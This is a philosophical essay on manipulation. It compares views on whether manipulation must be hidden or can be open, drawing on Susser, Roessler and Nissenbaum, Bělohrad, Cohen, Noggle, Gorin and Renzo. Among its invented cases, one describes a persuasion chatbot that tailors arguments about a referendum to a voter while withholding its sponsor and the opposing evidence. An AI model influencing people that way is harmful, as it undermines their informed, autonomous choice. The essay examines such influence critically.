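# Manipulation without deception: openly influencing what people believe and feel

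## What counts as influence, manipulation and deception, and what can be hidden

Influence is what one party does to change what another believes, feels or chooses. The party trying to make the change is the persuader, and the other is the audience, even if it is a single person. Arguments, threats, tears and advertisements all count. Philosophers have long written about argument and force, which are the two ends of this range. Manipulation lies somewhere between them, and for a long time it got little attention. The political theorist Alan Ware complained in 1981 that it was among the least studied concepts related to power. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, thought the complaint was still fair.

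Manipulation is hard to define partly because people use the word for very different behaviour, from influence that its target never notices to the obvious sulking of a husband or nagging of a child. Philosophers disagree about whether influence can still be manipulation when the audience sees what the persuader wants, and their disagreement is hard to follow without clearly defined terms.

### Persuasion, coercion, deception and manipulation

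A doctor wants a reluctant patient to take a drug the patient needs. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King used this example in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), one of the earliest sustained philosophical discussions of manipulation, and it reappears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). With a few added details, it can illustrate all four terms.

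The doctor might explain what the illness will do without treatment, how often the drug works and what its side effects are, and then leave the patient to make up his mind. That is rational persuasion: influence by reasons which the audience can examine and, if it finds them weak, reject. (Everyday speech is looser. People "persuade" each other by flattery and wheedling too, so a persuader need not be a rational one.)

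He might instead threaten to have the patient confined until he swallows the pills. That would be coercion, which uses force or the threat of it to make people do something or stop doing it. Some people also apply the word to peer pressure or advertising, but the narrower sense in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* excludes disapproval, emotional manipulation and wheedling. People disagree about how strong the pressure must be. Thomas Aquinas described a coerced person as someone forced by another so that "he is not able to do the contrary". In 1992, Michael Kligman and Charles Culver set a weaker requirement, that the incentives be so strong that nobody could reasonably expect a rational person to resist them. Threats have to be open, because a threat achieves nothing unless the victim understands it.

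A doctor might falsely tell a patient that his pills are vitamins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. If the patient doesn't believe the doctor, the doctor has lied without deceiving him. A true statement can also deceive. Suppose a doctor who has never prescribed a drug says that no patient of his has ever complained about it. If the patient concludes, as the doctor intended, that others have taken the drug without complaint, the doctor has deceived him. Philosophers call such a remark a palter. Their stock example is Bill Clinton's "There is no improper relationship", which was accurate in the present tense but invited people to believe that there had never been one. People can also deceive by staying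 silent or through their actions, such as packing a suitcase to make a thief think they are leaving on holiday.

Philosophers disagree about whether withholding information is deception. Chisholm and Feehan argued in 1977 that preventing a person from gaining a true belief is a kind of deception. On their view, someone who hides the newspaper page about a distant earthquake deceives the reader who never learns of it. Critics reply that lacking a true belief is different from holding a false one. For example, a person who doesn't know the capital of Estonia is not mistaken in the way that someone who thinks it is Riga is. If the critics are right, leaving out evidence is deception only when the audience ends up with a false belief and the persuader intends that result.

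The doctor could also let it show that a refusal will upset him. The patient, somewhat cowed, takes the pills to stay on good terms. Nobody has convinced him that the drug is a good idea or made it very hard for him to refuse, and he need not believe anything false. Faden, Beauchamp and King were interested in this option, which they called manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry opens with ten similar tactics. After failing to persuade a woman named Tonya by argument, a man named Irving might charm her, nag her, make her feel guilty, work on one of her fears or let her know that he will sulk.

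There is no agreed definition of manipulation. As a rough guide, it is influence that is neither coercion nor plain rational persuasion and that people usually think is open to criticism. A man who wears a good suit to a job interview coerces nobody, and he doesn't give much of a reason to hire him either, since how he dresses for an hour is poor evidence of what he is like the rest of the week. Yet it would be odd to call the suit manipulative. Some philosophers have proposed tighter definitions based on hiddenness, trickery or pressure, and a few think the word covers things too varied for any definition to fit. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, distinguish manipulation from nudging, which means arranging people's options to steer them without forbidding any, as when a cafeteria manager puts the fruit at eye level.

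"Manipulation" also has a use that has little to do with changing minds. Noggle discusses an example by the philosopher Joel Rudinow, in which a psychiatric clinic turns away a man named Smith, who then climbs a water tower. The police talk him down, take him for a suicide risk and bring him back to the clinic, where the admitting officer now has little choice but to give him a bed. Smith has changed what the police believe, but he has only limited the officer's options. Noggle calls the first psychological manipulation, which covers attempts to change a belief or a mood, and the second situational manipulation, which also includes redrawing electoral districts for advantage.

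### What an audience may not know

Anyone who calls an influence hidden owes an account of what exactly the audience fails to see. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, mention the manipulator's intentions, the process of influence and the outcome he is after. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, separates deceiving people about one's aims from deceiving them about one's means. Where the persuader works with evidence, a finer division helps. An audience may or may not know:

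1. that someone is influencing it;
2. what the persuader's aim is;
3. by what method the influence works;
4. who is behind it;
5. which evidence the persuader left out.

Suppose a householder receives a leaflet before a local vote on a bypass. It has "Vote No" in red across the top, a photograph of a child at a kerb, and the name of a group called Parents for Safe Streets. She knows that somebody is trying to influence her, and in which direction. She does not know that the owner of a nearby toll road paid for the leaflet, or that the owner's agency tested a dozen photographs and chose the one that most alarmed parents. She also does not know that two of the three traffic studies predict fewer accidents with the bypass, because the leaflet quotes only the third. If the toll company printed its own name on the leaflet, she would learn who is behind it, but not how the photograph was chosen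 or that the other studies exist.

Influence can be hidden in some respects and open in others. Most people who take the fruit placed at eye level never suspect that anyone is steering them. Othello knows that Iago is advising him but is wrong about the purpose of the advice. A surgeon who recommends an operation, and mentions the 90 per cent of patients who survive rather than the 10 per cent who die, hides neither her attempt to influence the patient nor her aim. But the patient may not notice the effect of the wording, which some evidence suggests makes patients more likely to agree.

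Influence is hidden when the audience does not know that it is happening, or does not know its aim, method or source. It is open when the audience knows its aim. Influence can be both, as with the bypass leaflet, whose aim is open but whose method and source are hidden. Missing evidence is separate because it concerns the subject under discussion, not the influence. A householder could know all about the toll company and its photographs and still not know about the two studies.

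Knowing something is also different from having it in mind. Jongepier and Klenk describe people who would say, if asked, that their smartwatch is designed to steer them, but who stop thinking about this while absorbed in a run. They call the knowledge "factive transparency" and the absorbed state "engaged opacity". An audience that learns of an attempt to influence it from a notice at the start of a conversation may not keep it in mind for long.

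Whether hidden influence always counts as deception depends on how deception is defined. Klenk argues that a persuader who hides his aims or means deceives in a broad sense, because the audience forms either a false view of his intentions or no view at all. A narrower definition requires a false belief, and hidden influence doesn't always produce one. For example, a customer who has never thought about the order of the cafeteria shelves believes nothing false about it.

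### Four cases

The following cases are invented. In each of them the audience knows what the persuader wants.

A father wants his grown daughter home for the New Year, but she has made plans with friends. "You go and enjoy yourself," he tells her, "your mother and I will sit by the phone." He repeats this twice, and it is true. The daughter has recognised this routine since she was twelve, but she still feels guilty and cancels. The philosopher Anne Barnhill published a similar case in 2014, which Klenk retells: a father says repeatedly that his daughter's trip to New York will make her parents sick with fear, and she gives up the trip.

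A salesman tells a customer that he earns a commission on a dishwasher and that he hopes she will buy it. He hands her six favourable reviews, all written in good faith by real owners. He keeps the unfavourable reviews in a drawer and does not mention them.

On a Friday, a colleague tells an office worker that nobody writes reports the way she does. She knows that when he compliments her on a Friday, he has a report due. The compliment still pleases her, and she writes the report for him.

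A voter opens a chatbot about a referendum on a congestion charge. She reads in the first message that she is talking to an AI system and that it will argue for a Yes vote. The chatbot then gives her accurate arguments, tailored to what she has typed about her commute. Nothing on the screen shows who is paying for the chatbot or what the arguments for a No vote are.

| Case | That someone is influencing her | Aim | Method | Who is behind it | Evidence left out |
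|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt trip | knows | knows | knows | knows | nothing that matters |
| Salesman | knows | knows | can guess | knows | does not know |
| Flattery | knows | knows | knows | knows | no evidence offered |
| Chatbot | knows | knows | knows in part | does not know | does not know |

### Whether it is manipulation, and whether it is wrong

Two people may disagree about whether the father manipulates his daughter, or they may agree that he does and disagree about whether he does anything wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation calls the first issue the identification question and the second the evaluation question.

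Few philosophers make wrongness part of the meaning of "manipulation", in the way that murder is wrongful killing. Allen Wood argued in 2014 that words like "manipulation" are more useful when they describe facts about a situation, because a moral argument can then start from those facts. In his example, a politician silences a heckler by skilful manipulation instead of calling security, and the audience might well applaud. Jongepier and Klenk set out a related argument. If someone asks what is wrong with social media, the answer that it can be manipulative sounds informative, and it would be much less so if "manipulative" already meant "wrong". On the other side, Noggle reports that Marcia Baron thinks a good account of manipulation has to explain why people commonly disapprove of it. A definition can do that without including wrongness, for instance by linking manipulation to deception,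 which people have separate reasons to dislike.

Someone who thinks manipulation is wrong must still say how wrong it is. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Tonya is a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb, and Irving is the interrogator who wants to know where it is. If manipulation is absolutely wrong, Irving may not use it even to save the city. If it is wrong pro tanto, it is always wrong to some extent, but the lives at stake can outweigh that wrong. Irving should still prefer a method without manipulation if he has one. If it is wrong only prima facie, circumstances can cancel the presumption against it, and Irving may then have no moral reason to look for another method. The prima facie view also fits theatre and sport, where playing on spectators' feelings or wrong-footing an opponent seems to need no excuse. Baron has defended a mix of the pro tanto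 and prima facie views, in which the presumption is sometimes cancelled and can still be outweighed when it isn't. In a 2025 book, Shlomo Cohen denies that manipulation is even typically bad. He counts many of the small things people do to put one another at ease as manipulation.

How someone answers the identification question limits how they can answer the evaluation question. Anyone who counts all influence except coercion and rational persuasion as manipulation, and thinks manipulation is always wrong, has to condemn the man in the interview suit. Cohen's milder verdict fits his broad use of the word.

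In the invented cases, too, whether someone manipulates and whether he acts wrongly can be separate questions. One critic may say that the father manipulates his daughter but is entitled to, because she has neglected her parents for years. Another may say that he isn't manipulating her if she deserves to feel guilty. Someone who sees no manipulation in the salesman's six true reviews may still think that he wrongs the customer, who buys the dishwasher without seeing the reviews in the drawer that describe its faults.

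## The view that manipulation must be hidden

Some philosophers think manipulation has to be hidden. They would say that the father doesn't manipulate the daughter who cancels her New Year plans, because she can see what he is doing. Nor does the man who praises the office worker on Fridays manipulate her, because she knows why he does it. If someone sees through an influence and gives in anyway, they would say that something else has moved her, such as open pressure or a poor reason.

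In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum start from how people feel when they find out that someone has manipulated them. A person who hands her purse to a robber at knifepoint knows why she did it, and she is angry about the threat. A person who discovers that she was manipulated feels "played". She looks back at her decision and realises that she did not understand her own motives at the time. They conclude that "manipulation is hidden influence" and compare its victims to puppets.

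The view also solves a problem of classification, which Klenk describes although he rejects the view. If manipulation could be open, an audience might see the influence and go along willingly, and then it is hard to say what was wrong with it. If they saw it and went along unwillingly, the case looks like coercion. Manipulation then seems not to be a distinct kind of influence. Requiring it to be hidden makes it distinct, because arguments and threats are both made openly. Joel Rudinow noticed this in 1978, when he wrote that manipulation seems "in some way more mysterious" than either.

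### What the manipulator hides

People who hold this view disagree about what must be hidden. In *The Concept of Manipulation*, Ware (1981) says it is the way the influence works, so that the audience does not know or does not understand how someone else is affecting its choices. Alan Strudler's version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, adds that the persuader's plan must succeed "only because the person is unaware" of it. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum add that the audience could not easily find out what was affecting its decision, even if it tried.

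They give the example of a psychiatrist who advertises online. If his contact details appear on a health website, where people are looking for a doctor, he probably manipulates nobody. But he does manipulate people if he has the advertisement shown only to those identified from data as probably depressed, at the hours when they are likely to feel worst. These readers know that they are looking at an advertisement and that the psychiatrist wants patients, but not why it was shown to them at that moment.

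Other philosophers identify manipulation by the persuader's intention. Ware noted that the sociologist Dennis Wrong had done so in 1979, following a tradition that included the political scientist David Easton. The philosopher Radim Bělohrad gave the idea its fullest defence in 2019, writing that "the manipulator always projects intentions that differ from her real intentions". Nathaniel Klemp, quoted in Cohen's *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?* (2023), calls manipulative actions "the antithesis of sincere ones". Iago fits this description, since he poses as Othello's friend while planning to ruin him. The psychiatrist doesn't obviously fit it, because he wants patients and says so in his advertisement.

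Whitfield (2022), in *On the concept of political manipulation*, requires something weaker than a concealed intention. On his definition, a manipulator tries to move someone away from what he thinks she wants, using methods that obscure his intentions and make them deniable. One of his examples is a lobbying organisation that makes its marketing material look like a utility bill so that people pay attention to it. An audience can be fairly sure of an intention that the persuader is still able to deny. If a host yawns loudly at eleven o'clock, his guests may have little doubt that he wants them to leave, but he can tell anyone who takes offence that he has had a long day.

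Robert Goodin's *Manipulatory Politics* (1980) defines manipulation as influence that is both deceptive and against the "putative will" of the people subject to it, meaning roughly what they can be presumed to want. Lying to someone to get her to her own surprise party is therefore not manipulation, provided that she likes surprises. Even with such a negative definition, Goodin found only a few of the cases in his catalogue of political manipulation "ethically worrisome", according to City Ethics' *Summer Reading*.

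### The argument from autonomy

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum give the most developed explanation of why it matters so much whether the audience notices. Their argument rests on autonomy, a person's capacity to make decisions that are really her own.

1. A person governs her own life when she decides for reasons that she recognises and accepts as hers.
2. She can accept or reject only what she notices, or what she would notice if she stopped to ask why she was deciding as she was.
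3. If she knows that someone is trying to move her, and how, she can treat this as one more fact to take into account. She can discount the advice, ask somebody else, or decide to go along with it.
4. If she doesn't know, she can do none of these things. The influence may lead her towards an end that she has not chosen, or make her act for a reason that she would not accept.
5. Hidden influence therefore takes part of the decision out of her hands, while open influence leaves the decision with her.

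On this account manipulation just is the taking over described in the fifth step, so it has to be hidden.

The same three philosophers show how far they will take the argument with two stories about a woman who loves martinis but ought not to drink. In the first, her friends don't want to drink alone, so they parade the finest martinis in front of her until she has one. In the second, she worries about her weight, and her friends secretly agree to post articles about the calories in alcohol where she will see them. She reads the articles and stays sober, as she thinks she should. The philosophers say that only the second group of friends manipulates her, because she knew what the first group was doing and could try to resist it, whereas the second group influenced her decision without her knowledge.

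The argument concerns only how the woman decides, so its verdicts may seem the wrong way round because the manipulated woman is better off. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum imagine someone whose lifelong bad habit vanishes overnight. He would be glad, but he might also be confused and suspicious about what had happened. Ware similarly says that people may approve of what manipulation achieves, and that the manipulated person may even have wanted it done, but that this approval doesn't extend to the process. Manipulation isn't unforgivable on either account. Susser and colleagues accept that saving a life could justify it, though they hold that it always does some harm.

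The third step is the most open to doubt. Knowing about an influence allows a person to think about it, but thinking about it may not weaken it. The daughter knows her father's routine and still feels guilty. A defender can answer that she keeps control as long as she can act against the feeling. Autonomy then depends on what she could do, not on how hard it would be. Klenk and Hancock raise a more general objection in *Autonomy and online manipulation* (2019). They think that a person can be fully autonomous and still be manipulated, and that researchers would have to test whether manipulative technology reduces people's autonomy at all. If they are right, the argument explains what is bad about some manipulation, but it cannot be used to define manipulation.

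### Could the persuader say it outright?

Bělohrad argues for the hidden-influence view differently, by claiming that manipulation is a form of deception. Cohen reduces his argument to two premises. The first is that no manipulator is fully transparent about his true intentions. The second is that this lack of transparency gives the audience a false belief about what is in the manipulator's mind, which makes it deception. It follows that all manipulation deceives, even when everything the manipulator says about the world is true. Bělohrad also concludes that manipulation is prima facie wrong, because deception is.

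(Cohen rejects both premises.)

Bělohrad accepts that people often see through manipulators, but he argues that what matters is whether the manipulator "can be truly explicit about her intentions". This gives a simple test, which is whether the influence could still succeed if the persuader also stated the real intention. Iago fails the test, since he cannot tell Othello that he is inventing his story to destroy him. The doctor from the earlier example who explains how a drug works passes, since he loses nothing by adding that he hopes the patient will take it. Dowding and Oprea have since proposed a "hypothetical disclosure test", which measures how manipulative an influence is instead of classifying it as manipulative or not.

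The result depends on how much the persuader has to state. The father could easily tell his daughter, "I want you home for the New Year," because she already knows it. It would be more awkward to say, "I'm mentioning the phone so that you'll feel too guilty to go." She might laugh, or lose her temper and leave. But she might well cancel anyway, because her parents really will still be sitting at home alone. The colleague could say, "Nobody writes reports the way you do, and I'm telling you because mine is due at five." This might even work better than the plain compliment if he said it with a grin. But if he doesn't believe the compliment, he can hardly admit that too.

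Bělohrad's test therefore doesn't settle either case. Both could pass, and then he would have to say that neither man manipulates anyone.

### Guilt and flattery in plain view

Most people would call the father manipulative, and many would say the same of the colleague. Defenders of the hidden-influence view can explain this in several ways.

One is to reclassify the case as coercion. Ware considers a parent who says of a small child, "he really knows how to manipulate both his parents". Ware thinks the parent is using the wrong word. If she understood what the child was doing, he may have "blackmailed" her, but he didn't manipulate her, and by claiming that he did she is trying to escape responsibility for giving in. Bělohrad treats an example of Rudinow's in the same way. A wife who wants her husband to stay at home sets out to seduce him and makes no secret of why. She can afford to be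 so frank, Bělohrad says, because she is certain that he cannot resist, and this makes it coercion. (He allows that some such cases may be neither coercion nor manipulation.)

Coercion is a poor description of the guilt trip, because the father makes no threat and uses no force, and his daughter could go to her party and feel bad about it. It is a worse description of the flattery, since "he said I write well" doesn't show that the office worker had no choice. Cohen attacks the coercion reply on similar grounds. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum have a better answer for cases like these. They say that if the audience could have resisted and didn't, it responded to bad reasons. That is plausible for the office worker, because a compliment is a weak reason to do someone else's report. It also keeps what is right in Ware's point about responsibility, since she can't tell her manager that the colleague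 tricked her. But it groups flattery with argument, although the colleague offered her no reason at all and relied on the pleasant feeling he gave her.

Defenders can also reply that the audience knows the aim but not the method. This works for the psychiatrist's advertisement, and it would work for the father if he had learned that his daughter gives in most easily after a bad week and had waited for one. In the case as described, she knows the method as well as he does. The office worker may underestimate how strongly praise affects her, but that isn't enough to make the influence hidden. Nobody fully understands how an influence works on them, so by that standard almost all influence would be hidden, including a good lecture.

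Deniability fits both cases much better. The father said "You go and enjoy yourself," so if his daughter accuses him of blackmail, he can point out that he told her to go. The colleague can ask whether a man isn't allowed to pay a compliment any more. Whitfield could therefore count both men as manipulators even though neither woman is fooled. But this definition no longer requires the audience to be ignorant, and the argument from autonomy depended on that ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also questions whether deniability is necessary. A teenager who nags for a new phone couldn't plausibly deny wanting one, and nagging is among the most common things people call manipulation.

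Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum suspect that open guilt trips are usually hidden ones that went wrong. On their account, the father meant to influence his daughter without her noticing, but she noticed. They would call him manipulative, because he keeps trying, but would not say that he has manipulated her. Bělohrad would say that he has, because he thinks the attempt is enough, just as a lie that nobody believes is still a lie. Either way, the explanation works only if the father hoped that she wouldn't notice. He can hardly have expected that after so many years of the same routine, and the colleague who gives a compliment every Friday makes little effort to hide anything.

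### What disclosure would do

If manipulation must be hidden, complete openness would end it. Klenk notes that, on this view, an influence would not have been manipulation if the audience had uncovered it. A persuader who wanted to stop manipulating people could keep using guilt, flattery or fear, as long as he told them what he was doing. He might still wrong them in other ways, such as by bullying them.

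How much he would have to tell them depends on what he is supposed to be hiding. One example is the chatbot that announces it will argue for a Yes vote on the congestion charge. If only concealed intentions matter, the announcement discloses most of what the voter needs to know, though she still doesn't know who is paying for the chatbot or what they want. But it doesn't tell her how the chatbot uses what she has typed about her commute, which matters if the concern is hidden methods.

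The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has pressed this difficulty by asking whether a government that puts graphic health warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them effective. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum think it need not, because smokers can guess why the pictures are there and roughly how they work. The case would be different if the alcohol industry had bribed officials to print the pictures, hoping that smokers would take up drinking instead, because the smokers' reasonable guess would then be wrong.

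Even this modest standard is hard to meet with a notice. Susser and colleagues say that telling people they are the target of manipulation will not neutralise it. People would also need to know who the manipulator is, what strategies he is using and why. A short notice leaves out most of that, and a long one overwhelms its readers. Susser and colleagues therefore also recommend limiting the collection of personal data, because a persuader without that data would find it much harder to learn where people are vulnerable.

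Klenk worries about the implication's practical effects. If an alert audience cannot be manipulated, a government can fight manipulation by teaching the public to spot the tricks, which is usually easier politically than restraining the people who use them.

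## The view that manipulation can happen in the open

People who complain about a manipulative relative often say that he knows how to push their buttons, and they can usually see him doing it. Cohen counts such cases among the clearest examples of manipulation, so he thinks a definition that leaves them out must be wrong.

Most of his examples are domestic. In one, a daughter makes a small decision about her own life that her mother dislikes. The mother brings up the hardship of raising her and asks, "how can you do this to me?" The daughter sees through this at once but reluctantly admits that it works on her. In another, Dan, who is feeling lazy, hands John a maths problem, saying that he finds it a bit too hard but that John will surely solve it in no time. John knows he has a weakness for such remarks, but he does the problem anyway. In a third, when Delilah wants Samson to talk about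 something he would rather keep to himself, she puts on a sexy robe before asking. Samson knows why she is wearing it, but he usually talks.

Cohen takes another example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. A couple are discussing a family camping trip that only one of them wants. That parent calls out, "Hey kids! Who wants to go on a camping trip?" and the children cheer. The other parent decides, correctly, that it is now better to go than to disappoint them. Cohen adds that the couple had agreed to settle such decisions between themselves, presumably because otherwise it would be fair to ask the children.

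He also mentions advertising, which is often labelled and works anyway. This example is weaker than those of the mother, Dan, Delilah and the camping parent, who hide much less. Readers of a labelled advertisement know its aim, but they may not know why they are seeing it or how it affects them, as with the psychiatrist who reaches people on their worst evenings.

### Why open seduction is not coercion

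Bělohrad's way of dealing with such cases is to call them coercion. Cohen offers four arguments against this, all of them about seduction.

People who act under coercion are usually not at fault, so if open seduction were coercion, an unfaithful husband could clear himself by proving that someone had openly seduced him. Cohen asks the reader to imagine him trying this defense in an alimony case. Sex after an open seduction would also seem to count as rape, since sex that a person has been coerced into is rape.

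The third argument extends Rudinow's story of the wife who seduces her husband to keep him at home. The husband notices that he can stay at home and get nothing or stay at home and be seduced, so he starts pretending that he needs to go out. His wife also sees what he is doing, but she still prefers to carry on. Each is now openly manipulating the other. On Bělohrad's view, each would be coercing the other in a game that both joined voluntarily.

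The last argument is about drug companies. Cohen says they often choose very attractive people to visit doctors and promote their products. The doctor knows what the visitor wants, and nobody would say that the visitor coerces the doctor. Nothing happens beyond some pleasant attention, yet the companies keep paying for the visits, which Cohen takes as a sign that they work. The visits might also work because the visitors bring useful information.

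This last case is the hardest for Bělohrad. He could answer the others by saying that he meant only seductions that the target cannot resist, and he does allow that some open influence may be neither coercion nor manipulation. But then he has to put the drug company's visitor, Dan and probably the mother in that third category, even though most of us would call them manipulative.

Cohen also argues that someone who sees an influence normally has more control over how she responds to it. If Delilah's robe coerces Samson when he understands what it is for, it should coerce him all the more when he doesn't. Hidden seduction would then be coercion too, although it is a standard example of manipulation.

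### Saying the intention aloud

Bělohrad's other defence was that a manipulator would undermine her attempt by stating her intention, even if her target had already guessed it. Cohen gives two answers. The first is that stating an intention is different from acting on it. A mother who only tells her daughter that she could make her feel guilty hasn't yet tried to. If the daughter is unmoved, that doesn't show that the guilt trip depended on secrecy.

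That is true, but Bělohrad can ask what would happen if the mother brought up the hardship and then added that she was doing so to make her daughter give in. Cohen concedes that this would normally spoil a guilt trip. His second answer is that such openness doesn't spoil every manipulation, and his example is the placebo that helps patients even when the doctor tells them it is a placebo. One such case would refute a claim about all manipulation, provided that it is manipulation, but it seems odd to call a doctor manipulative when she explains exactly what she is prescribing. Delilah may be a better example. She could tell Samson that she put the robe on to get him talking, and the robe would probably lose little of its effect.

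### Hidden intentions without deception

Cohen also argues that manipulators who do hide something need not be deceiving anyone. In a case from a 2018 paper, which Cohen repeats in 2023, a drug company knows that people associate blue with tranquillity more than they do orange, so it makes its tranquillisers blue. Customers come to believe, falsely, that these pills are stronger than a rival's orange ones, and they buy more of them. Cohen says that the company has manipulated their judgement without deceiving them, because the colour works by association and doesn't express a proposition that could be true or false.

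In a case Cohen calls "Stroke", Isaac has recovered well from a stroke, but a slight disability makes him feel worthless. His neighbour Nicole needs a shelf and is about to go to her favourite shop when she remembers how proud he used to be of his carpentry. She also knows that he is fond of her. She knocks on his door and says that she needs a shelf, and before she can finish her sentence he offers to go down and take measurements. Isaac thinks she came for his help and doesn't realise that she is trying to help him. Cohen says that she manipulates him by playing on his vanity and his fondness for her, but doesn't deceive him, because she does need a shelf and that is all she told him. He relies on a condition from the philosopher Thomas Carson, who holds that withholding information can be deception when there is a clear expectation, a promise or a professional duty to provide it. Neighbours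 don't owe one another an explanation of their motives.

Whether these cases show manipulation without deception depends on the definition of deception. If deceiving is intentionally causing a false belief, the company deceives its customers when it chooses the colour to make them think the pills are stronger. Nicole probably deceives Isaac too, since Cohen himself says she intentionally gave him a false belief about her purpose. Cohen needs a narrower definition, and Vladimir Krstić has criticised how he decides what counts as deception. Either way, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum could accept both examples, because they require manipulation to be hidden, not deceptive, and the customers don't know why the pill is blue, just as Isaac doesn't know why Nicole knocked.

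The case that manipulation can happen in the open therefore rests on the examples of the mother, Dan, Delilah and the camping parent, which seem to be enough. Anyone who insists that "manipulation" means hidden influence will need another word for what these four people have in common.

### Pressure short of coercion

If openness doesn't mark the boundary, something else must separate the mother's reproach from an honest argument. The difference might be pressure. Rational persuasion exerts none, so manipulation might be any influence that exerts some pressure, but less than coercion does. Faden, Beauchamp and King's example of the intimidated patient reflects this idea. Marcia Baron similarly describes a kind of manipulation that relies on threats that are easier to resist than coercive ones. On this view manipulation can be open, because some kinds of pressure, such as nagging, work only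 if people notice them.

But much manipulation involves no pressure. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, gives the example of someone who mentions his preferred option first because he knows the order affects what people choose. Cohen also doubts that the amount of pressure separates manipulation from coercion. Suppose a gang member stops a man in an alley and threatens to beat him up unless he hands over his shoes. In the same alley, a rich man who likes toying with people offers him a million dollars for them. The million may well be harder to refuse, but only the gang member coerces him.

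Defenders can give up the scale and say only that non-coercive pressure is one way to manipulate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers who write about pressure claim only this. For that reason, Rudinow's 1978 definition had two parts, so that a manipulator either deceives people or plays on a supposed weakness of theirs. This covers many more cases, but it doesn't explain why people call both manipulation.

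Baron has suggested that both come from a single vice, steering other people too much or in the wrong way. The opposite vice is steering them too little, as when a host lets a drunken guest drive home without a word. But a man who keeps pressing sound arguments on a friend who has asked him to stop is also trying too hard to influence her, and few people would call him manipulative.

### Making someone's state of mind worse

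In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), Robert Noggle holds that beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals, and that manipulating someone means trying to make hers "fall short of these ideals". A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention falls short if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. Deception is then one kind of manipulation, which works on beliefs. Barnhill's 2014 version adds that the result is typically not in the person's own interest, or is unlikely to serve it in the particular case.

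On this account, people can be manipulated even if they see what is going on. The daughter who gives up her New Year plans may know everything about her father's routine and still feel guiltier than she should. The account also explains why a person can appeal to feelings without manipulating anyone. Noggle thinks that making someone feel guilty about something clearly immoral is usually not manipulative, because guilt is then the right thing to feel. By "right" he means right by the persuader's own standards. A campaigner who spreads a fear he shares is therefore not manipulating people, even if there is nothing to be afraid of. Jason Hanna prefers an objective standard, under which the campaigner might be manipulating them.

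Pressure is a problem for Noggle, because a parent who buys a teenager a phone to stop the nagging need not believe anything false or feel anything inappropriate. In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020), he replies that manipulative pressure works only when its target acts akratically, taking the easy way out against her better judgement. His book *Manipulation* (2025) combines the two ideas by defining manipulation as influence that gets people to make mistakes, either in what they think or feel or in what they choose.

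Cohen answers with the camping trip. Once the children have cheered, the reluctant parent is right to go and isn't showing weakness of will, yet the other parent has surely manipulated him. Cohen's "Shrewd Beggar" makes the same point. A beggar watches a family until they go into an expensive chocolate shop, and then asks the father for money. The father's hand is already in his pocket and his children are looking at him. He often gives to charity and thinks that people in need should come first, and he gives the beggar money. According to Cohen, the beggar has manoeuvred him into giving without getting him to make any mistake.

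Noggle can partly reply that the camping parent changed the situation by creating a new disappointment, so the case is more like Smith's climb up the water tower than like a lie. Noggle's early account explicitly excluded such cases. Cohen objects that there is no sharp line between the two kinds of case, and notes that Noggle now discusses rearranged cafeteria shelves as manipulation too. The beggar may be less of a problem, because it isn't obvious that he manipulates anyone, and charities send out their appeals in December for much the same reason as his.

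Cohen also thinks the account covers too much. It seems to include wearing a smart suit to an interview, and Noggle himself is unsure whether to call such cases manipulation. If the suit is acceptable because everybody expects it, then the account relies partly on custom where it was supposed to rely on the ideals.

### Influence that does not track reasons

Moti Gorin looks at the persuader's relation to reasons. In one of his examples, Jacques believes in God and thinks that without God life would have no meaning and he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, finds the best arguments against God's existence and presents them to him. Jacques thinks them over carefully, accepts them and ends his life. Gorin thinks that James manipulated Jacques, even though nothing was wrong with the arguments or with Jacques's reasoning.

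He defines manipulation accordingly. As quoted by Cohen, the definition requires that one person deliberately and without coercion influences another to do something, and that at least one of four conditions holds:

1. The persuader believes that the other person lacks sufficient reason to do it.
2. He believes that she has sufficient reason, but this reason is not what motivates him.
3. Her reason does motivate him, but he deliberately leads her to act on a different one.
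4. He uses a means that doesn't reliably track reasons, such as background music or a powerful default option.

None of these conditions mentions what the audience knows. A persuader can meet any of them in full view.

Cohen's main complaint is that Gorin's conditions are too easy to meet. A friendly pat on a discouraged colleague's shoulder meets the fourth. Much ordinary advice may meet the second, because people who give good advice often have something to gain from it. In one of Cohen's examples, David hopes to meet a friend of Dina's at a party. Dina asks him whether she should go, and he tells her truthfully that people who could help her career will be there. Cohen sees no manipulation here. He then changes the example so that David seeks Dina out and gives her the same advice, knowing that she is attracted to him. Cohen thinks David does manipulate her in this version. David's hidden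 motive and the reason he gives Dina are the same in both versions, and nothing in Gorin's definition makes it matter who started the conversation.

Gorin could reply that David manipulates Dina both times, but harmlessly the first time. He would then have to say the same about a great many helpful people, and calling something manipulation would no longer be much of a criticism.

On Massimo Renzo's 2025 account, manipulation requires more than a bad motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that a manipulator intentionally interferes with people's "efforts to adequately respond to their reasons for action". The manipulator's aim is to make them fail to do what they have reason to do, or do it for the wrong reason. David's honest answer to Dina involves no such interference. Renzo also emphasises that manipulators use people's ability to reason instead of bypassing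 it, which fits the open cases well. The daughter does weigh her friends' party against her parents' evening by the phone, but her father has first given one of them more weight.

James's case is harder for Renzo to explain, since James seems to have helped Jacques reason. Renzo would need to show that James interfered with some reason Jacques had, or accept that James committed a terrible wrong of another kind.

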